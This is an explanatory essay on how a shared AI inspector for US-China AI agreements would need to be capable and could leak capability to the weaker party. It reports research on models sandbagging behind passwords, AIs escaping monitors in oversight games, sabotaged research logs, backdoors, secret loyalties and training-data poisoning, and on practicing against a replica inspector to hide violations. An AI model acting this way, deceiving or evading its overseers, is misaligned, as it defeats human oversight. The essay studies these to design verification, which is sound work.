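# How a shared AI inspector could transfer capability to the less advanced rival

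## What a shared AI inspector is and why its strength is a problem

A shared AI inspector is an AI system that rival states or companies both rely on to check that each is keeping an agreement about AI. No two states have one, but researchers who study how to verify AI agreements have been sketching parts of it since at least 2024. An inspector good enough for the job may be better than any AI the weaker party has, which would make it valuable to that party for more than inspection.

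Suppose two rival states agree to limit automated AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to design, test and train their successors. The leading party has the more capable AI. The lagging party fears that the leader will carry on in secret, since a forbidden experiment and a permitted one look the same from outside the data center. It therefore asks for an AI system to inspect the leader's code, research logs and models. This case is invented, but a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, addresses a similar situation. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research, and verification is a key part of the treaty because the parties do not trust each other.

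### Models, weights and access

The kind of AI model discussed here consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model. They run huge amounts of text and other data through the program on thousands of specialized chips, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly at each step to improve the output. Fine-tuning is further, much cheaper training of a finished model. It can give the model a specialty or strip out safeguards that the original developer put in.

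A party with a copy of a model's weights can run the model unsupervised, fine-tune it, and keep it if the agreement collapses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in 2024, at about 812 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

Access through an interface gives much less. The user sends questions and receives answers while the model stays on its owner's machines, and the owner can record the questions, refuse some of them or end the service. Auditors call this black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a study of AI auditing, treats it as the minimum any auditor should have. Harack (2026) says in *AI Verification* that developers now generally give outside evaluators only this access, without showing them the training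 data, the algorithms or the weights.

A party's frontier consists of its most capable systems, including unreleased ones. An agreement on automated research would mostly concern unreleased systems, which an outsider cannot query at all without the owner's permission.

### What the inspector would do, and why it might replace people

In the invented case, the inspector would receive the leader's training code, records of which jobs ran on which chips, the logs of its research agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and some form of access to the models. Much like an auditor checking a company's books, it would match the declared activities against the records, look for gaps and follow up anything odd, perhaps by putting test questions to a model or rerunning part of the training. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of claims that a verification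 scheme might have to check. One is that a given set of chips, for instance those used for internal AI research, is running a specific model that has passed certain tests. Another is that training is following the agreed code and data.

The inspector's output could be very short. Scher and Thiergart describe AI systems, such as an "Evaluations Bot", that do a large amount of work on sensitive data and then output only a harmless final result. Under the invented treaty, the result might be a single word, "compliant", "violation" or "unclear", with a list of any files that a joint committee of humans should review.

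Most bilateral arms control has not used a shared inspector. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements, and in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, each side sends its own people to inspect the other. The equivalent here would be for the lagging party to send its own AI, which may be too weak to understand what it is inspecting.

An inspectorate could still send humans, if there were enough of them. Scher and Thiergart cite a rate of about 1,000 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 writing text on 16 chips. A token is a word or part of a word, on average about three quarters of an English word, so those 16 chips can produce some 65 million words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so keeping up with the 16 chips would take about 540 full-time readers. The inspectorate could read only a sample, since a large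 violation should leave many traces. But a one-in-a-thousand sample from 16,000 chips would need the same 540 readers. All of them would have to be able to follow frontier AI research, and many of the people with that ability work for the companies under inspection. A team that took six months to read the logs might also end up reporting on models the developer had already replaced.

A human inspector also cannot unlearn a rival's training code after studying it. Harack points out that people can design computer code to retain and transmit nothing beyond what the job requires, and that both sides can examine that code beforehand, down to the byte. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) applies this idea to AI models. A capable model could serve as the trusted third party between two owners of private data, provided it keeps no memory of the task and limits on its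 inputs and outputs stop the data from leaving.

The two arguments are not equally strong. People can read the program that surrounds a model and perhaps prove it correct, but nobody can do that for billions of weights. The parties could therefore erase every trace of an inspection and still not know whether the verdict was sound. The 2025 paper assumes that the model is trustworthy, whereas Scher and Thiergart warn that a model capable enough for a given task may not be. They add that models would need to resist jailbreaks (inputs written to make a model break its own rules) much better than they did in 2024. This matters in an inspection because the leader supplies nearly everything the inspector reads and could plant a jailbreak anywhere in it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart guessed that AI systems for this kind of confidential work would take one to four years to develop.

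### Why strength is the difficulty

A reliable audit needs a strong inspector. If the leader's own frontier models wrote the code and ran the experiments, a much weaker system may miss a forbidden project logged as routine maintenance. Both sides also have to trust the inspector and use it. The lagging party has little reason to accept a finding of compliance from a machine its rival built, unless it can test the machine and satisfy itself that the rival did not train it to overlook certain things. If the machine comes from somewhere else, the leader has similar reasons to distrust it and also fears that it will leak its secrets. Once the lagging party trusts and uses a strong inspector, it can gain capability that it lacked.

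Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is twelve months ahead of the lagging party, and that a sound audit needs an inspector no more than four months behind the leader's frontier. The inspector is then at least eight months ahead of anything the lagging party owns. If the lagging party demands the inspector's weights so that it can check them, and gets them, it immediately gains at least eight months of progress.

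Capability transfer here means any gain in what the lagging party can build or do that it owes to the inspector. It can happen without anyone handing over weights. The lagging party may learn from using the inspector's answers over a long period, and it may also learn from the findings. If the inspector reports that the leader broke the agreement by using a particular training method, the lagging party learns that the method is worth trying. In that case it gains know-how, meaning knowledge of how to build or test strong systems, rather than a strong system itself. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, sees the same hazard in ordinary technical talks between the two governments, since in some areas there is "a fine line" between working out how to test for a capability and working out how to build it.

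Each obvious remedy weakens another part of the scheme. The parties could agree on a weaker inspector, which is safe to share but misses things. Or they could run a strong one inside secure computing hardware, which runs an agreed program on private data without exposing the data, but the lagging party would then have to trust the hardware and a model it may not examine. All verification involves a trade-off between transparency and security, which Harack and colleagues discuss in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Usually the secrets belong to the party under inspection, but a shared AI inspector also needs protecting, and it becomes more valuable the better it audits. Two companies under a common limit would face the same problem on a smaller scale, with customers and investors at stake instead of national security.

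### Where matters stand at the end of 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but none of the terms they have announced provides for inspections. The dialogue dates from the summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. China presented it as a formal outcome of the summit, but the United States had issued no parallel statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared. The report warned that concerns over access, verification and relative advantage could easily upset any talks on AI safety.

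Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two sides agreed to exchange views on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but that public statements did not explain who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

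Two days later, the presidents met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed on one substantive point, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centers. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

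A government that is cutting off a rival's access to rented chips is unlikely to lend that rival a near-frontier model for any purpose. Sheehan thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible at present, and proposes that each country work on safety in parallel for its own reasons. If he is right, a shared inspector has no treaty to verify yet. That leaves time to improve the designs, which are still immature.

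The most recent joint work is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. The paper, by twelve authors from the United States, China and elsewhere, examines how the two countries could turn broad aims into claims that can be checked. It discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Other writers' proposals seem to fit these categories. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong says that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* outlines monitoring equipment that rival states could add to existing data centers. A shared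 AI inspector would most naturally count as oversight, but it would rely on the other two approaches because it needs proof that the records are genuine and a secure place to run. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and call for more research, testing, and work with public authorities and industry before anyone can identify arrangements that both countries would accept.

No rivals have used a shared AI inspector. The closest trial was a demonstration among friendly organizations, which the nonprofit OpenMined ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Harack recounts that the participants could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on private data from more than one organization. Cankaya presents his design as a working draft and asks experts to point out its errors. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* does describe a state pressing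 for AI-assisted checks on a rival's projects, using its ability to cripple those projects as leverage.

Existing work covers the transfer problem mostly in parts. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list advancing a rival's capabilities as one risk of cooperation, along with tampering and the exposure of sensitive information. Harack discusses the secrecy of the tests, which matters because a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a developer who sees the questions in advance can train a model to pass them. Scher and Thiergart worry about whether a capable inspector would be trustworthy, and about leaks from the inspected party. All of them treat the inspector mainly as a tool that might fail or leak, and give much less attention to the possibility that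 the lagging party could acquire the inspector's own capability.

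## How capable the inspector must be

The minimum level is the lowest inspector capability at which an audit of the leading party's systems is reliable enough for the agreement. It depends mostly on what the agreement forbids. An inspector can enforce a limit on the number of chips in a building by counting them, but to enforce a ban on research that makes AI more capable, it has to read the work of the leader's best researchers, human or artificial, and judge what that work will lead to.

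### Counting chips and matching workloads

Inspectors need the least capability to check rules about chips and computing time. Scher and Thiergart think they could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and putting up cameras to make sure that none leave. The next step is compute accounting, in which each data center keeps a register of its jobs, the inspectors check the register, and the owner shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden project. A spreadsheet could do the arithmetic. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which gives 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified jobs took up 7 million of them, only 200,000 remain, too few for a training run that needs a million.

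Checking the register is harder, because it means matching each declared job to what the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that record power use, and security features inside the chips. Developers usually save copies of a model's weights during training, so an inspector can also take one copy, rerun the next stretch of training with the declared code and data on computers that both sides trust, and see whether the result matches the next copy. If 1% of the stretches are false and the inspector reruns 300 at random, the chance of including at least one false stretch is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, however capable the inspector is.

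Hardware can prevent some violations, so the inspector doesn't need to detect them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips and restricting the connections between groups, so that text can get out but the much larger data flows needed for training across groups cannot.

Most of the unsolved problems here are in engineering. Baker and colleagues list devices that nobody has yet built or seriously tried to defeat, and small computing sites that both sides can guard. AI might help with one item on their list, recognizing code or data that a cheating developer has designed to pass a partial rerun. For the other items, almost any level of AI capability will do.

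The parties could therefore avoid needing a strong inspector by writing an agreement only about chips and computing time, but such rules are imprecise. As Baker and colleagues point out, proving that a training run stayed under a certain number of operations does not prove that the limit dealt with the danger. Algorithms also improve, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year. And parties that want to stop dangerous research while safety research continues cannot separate the two with a limit on chip-hours.

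### Testing a model, and noticing when it holds back

An agreement might instead require a model to score below some level on a test of dangerous knowledge before its developer releases it. The inspector then has to confirm that the tested model is the one the developer uses, and that the test ran as agreed. Secure hardware can do most of that by comparing the weights and code. Grading is easy if the questions are multiple-choice, but if the model has to carry out a week of research, the grader has to be able to tell good research from bad.

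A low score can also mean either that the model can't do the task or that it is underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer could have trained the model to sandbag, or the model could do it without the developer intending it.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well people with good tools can detect models that deliberately underperform. A red team prepared five models. It trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password, and it could also give any of the five harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to find the two sandbaggers. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the blue team had classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger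 and wrongly flagging all three of the other models. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

The retraining worked better than that score suggests. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was a poor way to identify the sandbagging ones. But verifying an agreement about dangerous capabilities mainly requires finding out what a model can do, and undoing the underperformance is enough for that, even without proof that it was deliberate.

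However, somebody has to supply the correct answers. The blue team used up to sixteen from Claude Opus 4.1, which was stronger than the models the team was testing, in place of answers that human experts might write. If the model under test is the leader's best, there may be no stronger one. The inspectorate would then need people who can solve the problems themselves, or an inspector about as capable as the model. It would also need the leader's permission to retrain its most valuable model. Taylor and colleagues add that models that hold back until given a password may be easier to restore than models that hold back because of goals they have acquired.

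Developers have the same difficulty with their own systems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company used the older GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor the stronger Astra in some tests, but doubted that it could reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra.

### Telling safety research from capabilities research

Some rules would require the inspector to classify research. The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, gives a good example in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The paper contains four tentative proposals for how the US government could slow down its own companies, and they differ a lot in what an auditor would have to do.

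The simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. Auditors would only have to check that the chips were being used for that. A looser version would reserve perhaps 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research. This would give a company that would rather build a stronger model a reason to call its work safety research. AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to tell safety research from work on stronger models, because the company knows more than they do and because most research will probably be a mixture of the two. For instance, a way of making models follow instructions more reliably makes them both safer and more useful.

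The group would avoid the question by requiring companies to publish the code and results of whatever they counted as safety research. A company that labeled capabilities research as safety research would pay for all the computing but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. Auditors would mostly check that the work had been published.

This is clever, but it still requires some judgement. Companies could apply to withhold sensitive parts, and auditors would have to check that these didn't include an advance in capabilities. Companies might also keep their best code out of any work they had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their best models. AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, low enough that it would not matter much if all of it went to capabilities, and raising it once the exceptions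 work properly.

Another proposal would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would look at what a newer model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research, which the group thinks is "doable with some iteration". That seems right, since recognizing AI research is easier than predicting what it will lead to. The most ambitious proposal would limit each company to creating perhaps a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate that risk, so they would need to understand nearly everything the company is doing.

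AI Futures Project is more optimistic about detecting sandbagging than the results of the auditing game suggest. It expects auditors to catch a company that trains its models to do badly on tests, partly by retraining the models and partly by having AI auditors read all of the company's AI research for signs of such training. The second method replaces testing the model with reading research records, so its success depends on how well the AI auditors can read them.

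### Weak overseers and strong systems

Researchers can look for the minimum level by having AI systems of different strengths oversee one another and seeing where oversight fails. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini". In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a third judges. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful function in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, a fictional company's AI tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it.

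The researchers rated the models in Elo points, a system that comes from chess. For general capability they used Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that reflects which models' answers people prefer. They then gave each model further ratings for how well it played Guard and Houdini in each game. If the Guard's game rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

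A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of games, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. An extra point of general capability does not necessarily add one point to a model's rating in a game. A model that is too weak to play at all gains nothing from a small improvement, and a model that already plays perfectly cannot improve further. Between those extremes, the researchers fitted a straight line for each game, and its slope is the number of game rating points gained per extra point of general capability.

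They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general capability. The estimates were 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 9.4% for Wargames and 51.7% for Debate. A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so that figure is little better than chance. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, so a single direct audit would do no better.

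The 10% figure for Backdoor Code probably makes a weak inspector's chances look worse than they are. In the games actually played, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half the time against the weakest Guards, so the 10% seems to come from extending the trend lines beyond the models tested. Stronger Houdinis also won more often only because their code worked more often. Among backdoors that worked, those written by strong models were no more likely to fool the Guard than those written by weak ones. The leader's systems will certainly write working code, so an inspector could not rely on their backdoors failing to work, but the gap in capability may not hurt it much either.

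In Debate and Wargames, the Houdini's general capability made little difference, while stronger Guards did better. If real inspections worked the same way, the inspector's minimum capability would be closer to a fixed standard than to a fixed distance behind the leader. But relying on this would be unwise, because the Houdinis were models from 2025 or earlier that had been prompted to play a part, and people could often spot their backdoors at a glance.

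### AI auditors in 2026

A more recent experiment comes much closer to what a treaty inspector would do. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human researcher carried out ten new AI safety projects honestly, then repeated them while trying to distort the conclusions, which produced ten honest records and twelve corrupted ones. Auditors received the final report, code, results and a log of the work, and had to say how likely sabotage was and exactly what was wrong. Twenty-five people performed 104 audits, with 90 minutes for each and AI assistants to help. Nine AI models also audited the records on their own.

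The study's main score, AUROC, is the probability that an auditor rates a random corrupted record as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. The human auditors scored 0.59, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.73 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.74. The human auditors fully identified 17% of the 33 planted flaws, compared with 32% for Fable 5.1. The sample is small enough that the best models' advantage could be luck, though only the human auditors could run experiments.

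AI auditors with greater general capability tended to audit better. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, had a correlation of 0.84 with finding the flaws and 0.59 with AUROC. Nine models are too few to establish a law. The saboteur was also the same person throughout, so the study shows that stronger auditors do better against a fixed opponent, but not how quickly an auditor gets worse as its opponent gets stronger, which is the number an agreement would need.

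Even the best of these auditors would be inadequate for a treaty, because real violations are likely to be rare. Suppose 10 projects in 1,000 are corrupt. At the error rates Shenoy and colleagues measured for human auditors, using one reasonable threshold, auditors would flag about five of the corrupt projects and about 307 honest ones, so more than 98% of the accusations would be false. The AI auditors scored better, but the researchers do not think they would be reliable either where sabotage is rare. A hostile state would also choose its best-hidden project, and no auditor, human or AI, identified any flaw in the two cases the saboteur had rated hardest to catch.

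Before six of the study's honest experiments began, researchers and ten leading AI models predicted the results. The researchers' answers were fully correct 40% of the time, and no model did better than 47%. An inspector that had to decide beforehand whether a project would advance capabilities would be making the same kind of prediction, so even a frontier model might do it badly.

A stronger inspector can also give less useful results. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) used one model to probe another and a third to score the answers. Replacing a medium-sized auditor with a large one made it harder to separate safe models from models that had lost their safeguards. For small targets, AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.905. The larger auditor pressed harder, so the safe models' scores dropped towards those of the unsafe ones, which were already near the bottom. For this reason, the paper treats AUROC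 as the wrong way to choose an auditor and recommends matching the auditor's capability to the target's. A shared inspector has to examine both parties' systems, and one that suits the leader's might be too strong to compare the lagging party's usefully.

Better tools do not fully make up for a weak inspector. *AuditBench* (2026) tests AI investigators on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some tools produced accurate clues about the hidden behavior, but the investigator did not always use them well.

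### The largest workable gap

For the more demanding rules, then, it makes sense to write the minimum level as the leader's frontier minus the largest workable gap. The largest workable gap is how far the inspector can be behind the leader's best system and still audit it reliably enough. The straight lines that Engels and colleagues fitted show what it depends on. Let $h$ be the inspector's advantage in game points over a leader's system of equal general capability. Let $m$ be the number of game points that the inspector loses for each point of general capability it lacks, and $p$ the success rate that the agreement requires. Rearranging the Elo formula gives

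$$\text{largest workable gap} = \frac{h - 400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}}{m}$$

The term after the minus sign is 382 points for a success rate of 90%. If $h$ is 500 and $m$ is 1 (both invented values), the inspector can be up to 118 points behind the leader's best system, or up to 309 behind if the parties accept a 75% success rate. But if the task gives the inspector no advantage, so that $h$ is zero, a 90% success rate requires an inspector 382 points ahead of the leader's best system, which nobody has.

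The inspector has such a large advantage in counting chips that the gap hardly matters. For classifying research and noticing sandbagging, nobody seems to have measured $h$ or $m$. The parties can increase $h$ without a stronger inspector, for example by letting the inspector retrain the leader's models or by keeping logs that the developer cannot alter. They can also run the inspector more than once. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, with half credit for partial answers, two audits by GPT-5.6 Sol together found 41% of the flaws, while one audit by Fable 5.1, the best single auditor, found 37%. The combined score assumes that someone can pick out the correct diagnoses from the reports. Adding more audits also has limits, since all the human and AI reports together still left 13 of the 33 flaws without a full diagnosis.

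None of these experiments took place at a real site or against a hostile state. The logs in Shenoy and colleagues' study were a true record of the work, whereas a state might forge its logs or move the forbidden project to another building. The investigations were also shorter than a real one might be. The blue team in the sandbagging game had the equivalent of six weeks of one person's work, while an inspectorate could spend months, interview staff and hear from whistleblowers. The results could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Forgery seems the more serious omission, since extra months don't help much if the inspector is reading the wrong records.

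The workable gap may also shrink. Monitors currently learn a lot from the reasoning that models write down as they work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts in *Loss of Oversight* and reached a similar conclusion about auditing in general. Introducing that report, Taylor (2026) named the general growth of model capabilities as the dominant problem.

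The minimum capability an inspector needs rises as the leader's models improve. If an inspector can be at most four months behind the leader, one that is exactly four months behind today will be too weak as soon as the leader improves. An agreement that halted the leader's progress would also stop the minimum from rising, but one that only slowed progress would require a steady supply of stronger inspectors.

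## Transfer through checking the inspector itself

An inspector strong enough for the harder rules would probably come from the leader, or from a company on its territory. The lagging party will want to examine it before relying on it, and again each time a stronger one replaces it. That examination can transfer capability before the inspector is put to use.

### What a supplier could hide

A supplier could train the inspector to overlook certain violations. It could also give the inspector a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The inspector would usually check both parties, so it would also read the lagging party's code and records, and the supplier could have trained it to pass on what it found.

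Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a more ambitious version, the secret loyalty, in which a model works for someone's interests across many situations without needing a trigger. They judge that current models cannot yet scheme for a hidden master but may soon be able to. They worry mainly about foreign agents or company insiders tampering with American models. A supplier that wanted to deceive its own customer would have an easier job, because it controls all of the training.

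Alexander Glaser, who works on nuclear verification at Princeton University, describes the same danger in warhead inspection. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), he says that if you own the weapon, build the machine and control the inspection site, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light". The leader in an AI agreement would own the systems under inspection, and might well also build the inspector and control the site.

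Cankaya holds that a party should distrust any software it did not make at home, even after inspecting it, unless someone can formally verify the software, meaning prove mathematically that it does what its specification requires. Formal verification is not feasible for a large AI model, so no examination would make a rival's inspector acceptable under this rule. Cankaya's own design has no digital part that both sides must trust. That works for checking which program ran, because each side can repeat the calculation on its own machines. But the quality of a judgement about research depends on the model that makes it, and the lagging party has no equally good model with which to repeat the judgement.

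### Authentication and certification

Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on a similar problem since about 1990. A future treaty might require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it. A radiation detector can do that, but its raw measurements would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. The inspecting party therefore needs to be confident that the device reports accurately, and the host, the party under inspection, needs to be confident that it reveals nothing sensitive. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, call the process of gaining the first kind of confidence "authentication" and the second "certification". Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, reduces both to a single test of whether the equipment does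 what the parties agreed and nothing else.

MacArthur and colleagues write that either demand is fairly easy to meet alone, but meeting both is difficult, partly because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. They propose that the two sides design the device together and that the host certify several copies. The inspecting party then picks one copy at random for the inspection and takes another home to take apart. If the host had rigged every copy, the one taken home could reveal the tampering. If it had rigged one copy in five, that copy would have a one-in-five chance of being used in the inspection.

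This procedure is possible because the measurements are secret but the device is not. A state loses little if its rival learns to build the same radiation detector. MacArthur and colleagues require the device to hold nothing classified when it is switched off, and they want documentation detailed enough for an independent party to build another one. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) write in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* that authentication requires "complete openness in all hardware and software".

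Applied to an AI inspector, these rules would give away what the supplier most needs to protect. The copy taken home would be a full set of weights, and documentation good enough to build another would be the leader's training recipe. In warhead inspection, openness about the device helps both sides, and MacArthur and colleagues' design principles for authentication and certification are nearly identical. When the device is a near-frontier model, the party that has to trust it still benefits from openness, but every extra disclosure harms the party that built it.

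### From test questions to the weights

The examination that gives away the least about the leader's technology is a black-box test. The lagging party sends the inspector sample records, some with planted violations, and sees which violations the inspector finds. The lagging party learns what it can from the answers, which also give it a fairly good measure of how capable the leader's models are.

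Such tests can show that the inspector is competent, but they are a poor way to find a backdoor. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast number of possible inputs. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10¹⁶ such sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 300 years. Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box tests inadequate for national security purposes.

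The next step is grey-box access. The model stays on its owner's machines, but the examiner sees some of its internal activity and the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and may be allowed to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning could help expose an inspector that is sandbagging by overlooking violations on purpose, since retraining undid the sandbagging in Taylor and colleagues' game. The lagging party could fine-tune the inspector on a few known violations and check whether it suddenly became better at finding others. While it had this access, though, the lagging party could also adapt a near-frontier model to its own purposes.

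Next comes white-box access, which the parties would have to define. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term for access to a model's weights, architecture and internal activity, and puts training data and source code in a separate category. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data, the settings and the whole process that produced the model. An agreement that promised white-box access without listing what that covers would leave the parties arguing about the most valuable part.

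### What possession of the weights gives

In one form of sealed use, an examiner studies the weights in a guarded room and cannot take them out. An examiner that receives its own copy of the weights can do much more with them than examine them.

The lagging state can use the model as research labor. At the rate mentioned earlier, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 16 chips, so a state with 16,000 chips to spare could run a thousand copies day and night. They could write code, design experiments and help train the state's next model. In the invented case where the inspector is eight months ahead, every copy would be better than the state's best existing model. The number of chips limits this gain, because the copies compete with the state's other uses for chips.

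The holder can also retrain the model for other work. *AuditBench* shows how much a modest amount of extra training can change. It started with Llama 3.3 70B, a model Meta released openly, and gave different copies behaviors that ranged from flattering users to opposing AI regulation. It then trained the copies not to admit to those behaviors. A state could similarly retrain an inspector to do general programming or find security flaws. The inspector would be a good starting point, since a model that can follow frontier AI research already has most of the ability needed to do that research.

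Whoever holds the weights also learns something about the model's design, because running the model requires knowing its architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers and how they connect. The weights don't directly show which data the developer chose or how it ran the training, so the lagging party would have a finished model without the full method for making another.

Having a copy of the inspector also makes cheating easier. Cankaya warns that attackers can secretly practice on replicas of a verification system. The lagging party could disguise a forbidden project, run its copy on it, and revise the disguise until the copy found nothing. The leader could do this from the start because it built the inspector. Giving the lagging party the weights may therefore increase its trust in the inspector, but it also gives the leader a reason to trust inspections of the lagging party less.

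### Flaws that no efficient test can find

Even full access to a model's weights may not be enough to detect a hidden flaw. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a client who pays an untrusted supplier to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. They proved that the supplier can add a hidden flaw to any classifier such that a client who can only query it cannot practically find even one input on which it differs from the honest version. For certain simple kinds of model, they also proved that no efficient test (one whose running time stays manageable as the model grows) can distinguish the flawed model from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

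The stronger result does not cover large language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it extends to other popular training methods. An examiner who wants certainty still has to take the result seriously, because if a sound model and a flawed one look the same, the examiner can only check how the supplier made them.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the supplier could prove it ran the agreed training program, using random numbers that it did not choose alone. (Training uses random numbers, for example to set the starting weights.) The proof would take considerably more computing than the training. The approach suits a supplier that only rents out computing power to run a standard method, and they found the case much harder when the supplier contributes expertise, as the leader would. The lagging party would have to know the leader's method to check that the leader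 had followed it.

The lagging party also cannot count on removing a flaw by training the delivered model a little more, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that some of these flaws survive further training.

### Training records and joint training

A full record of training would be enormous. Banerjee and Aarne suggest it might contain the weights before and after every step, the data used in that step, the random numbers and the settings. If the weights take up 812 gigabytes and training has 100,000 steps, storing one copy of the weights per step would take about 81 petabytes. They expect storage to be a major obstacle. They also say that training does not normally give exactly the same result twice, so an auditor who reran it might struggle to rule out foul play.

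Searching the data has limits too. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9% of planted text. By their estimate, an attacker could still succeed by planting less than 0.0003% of the training data. They know of no technique that detects some of the newer, disguised kinds of planted text.

Despite that uncertainty, the lagging party would have received the leader's code, settings and choice of data, which the leader could not take back. This training know-how may be worth more than the weights because it helps its owner build later models, whereas a stolen or shared model becomes outdated.

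A newer paper, Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), is more encouraging about what examiners can find. It considers hidden rules that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples, where the attacker has marked some inputs as triggers. An examiner with the weights can reconstruct such a rule from no more labeled examples than the attacker used, because the training procedure that taught the rule to the attacker's model can also teach it to the examiner's. If the backdoor fails on at most 5% of triggers and misfires on at most 5% of other inputs, the reconstruction will be wrong on at most 5% of inputs overall. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

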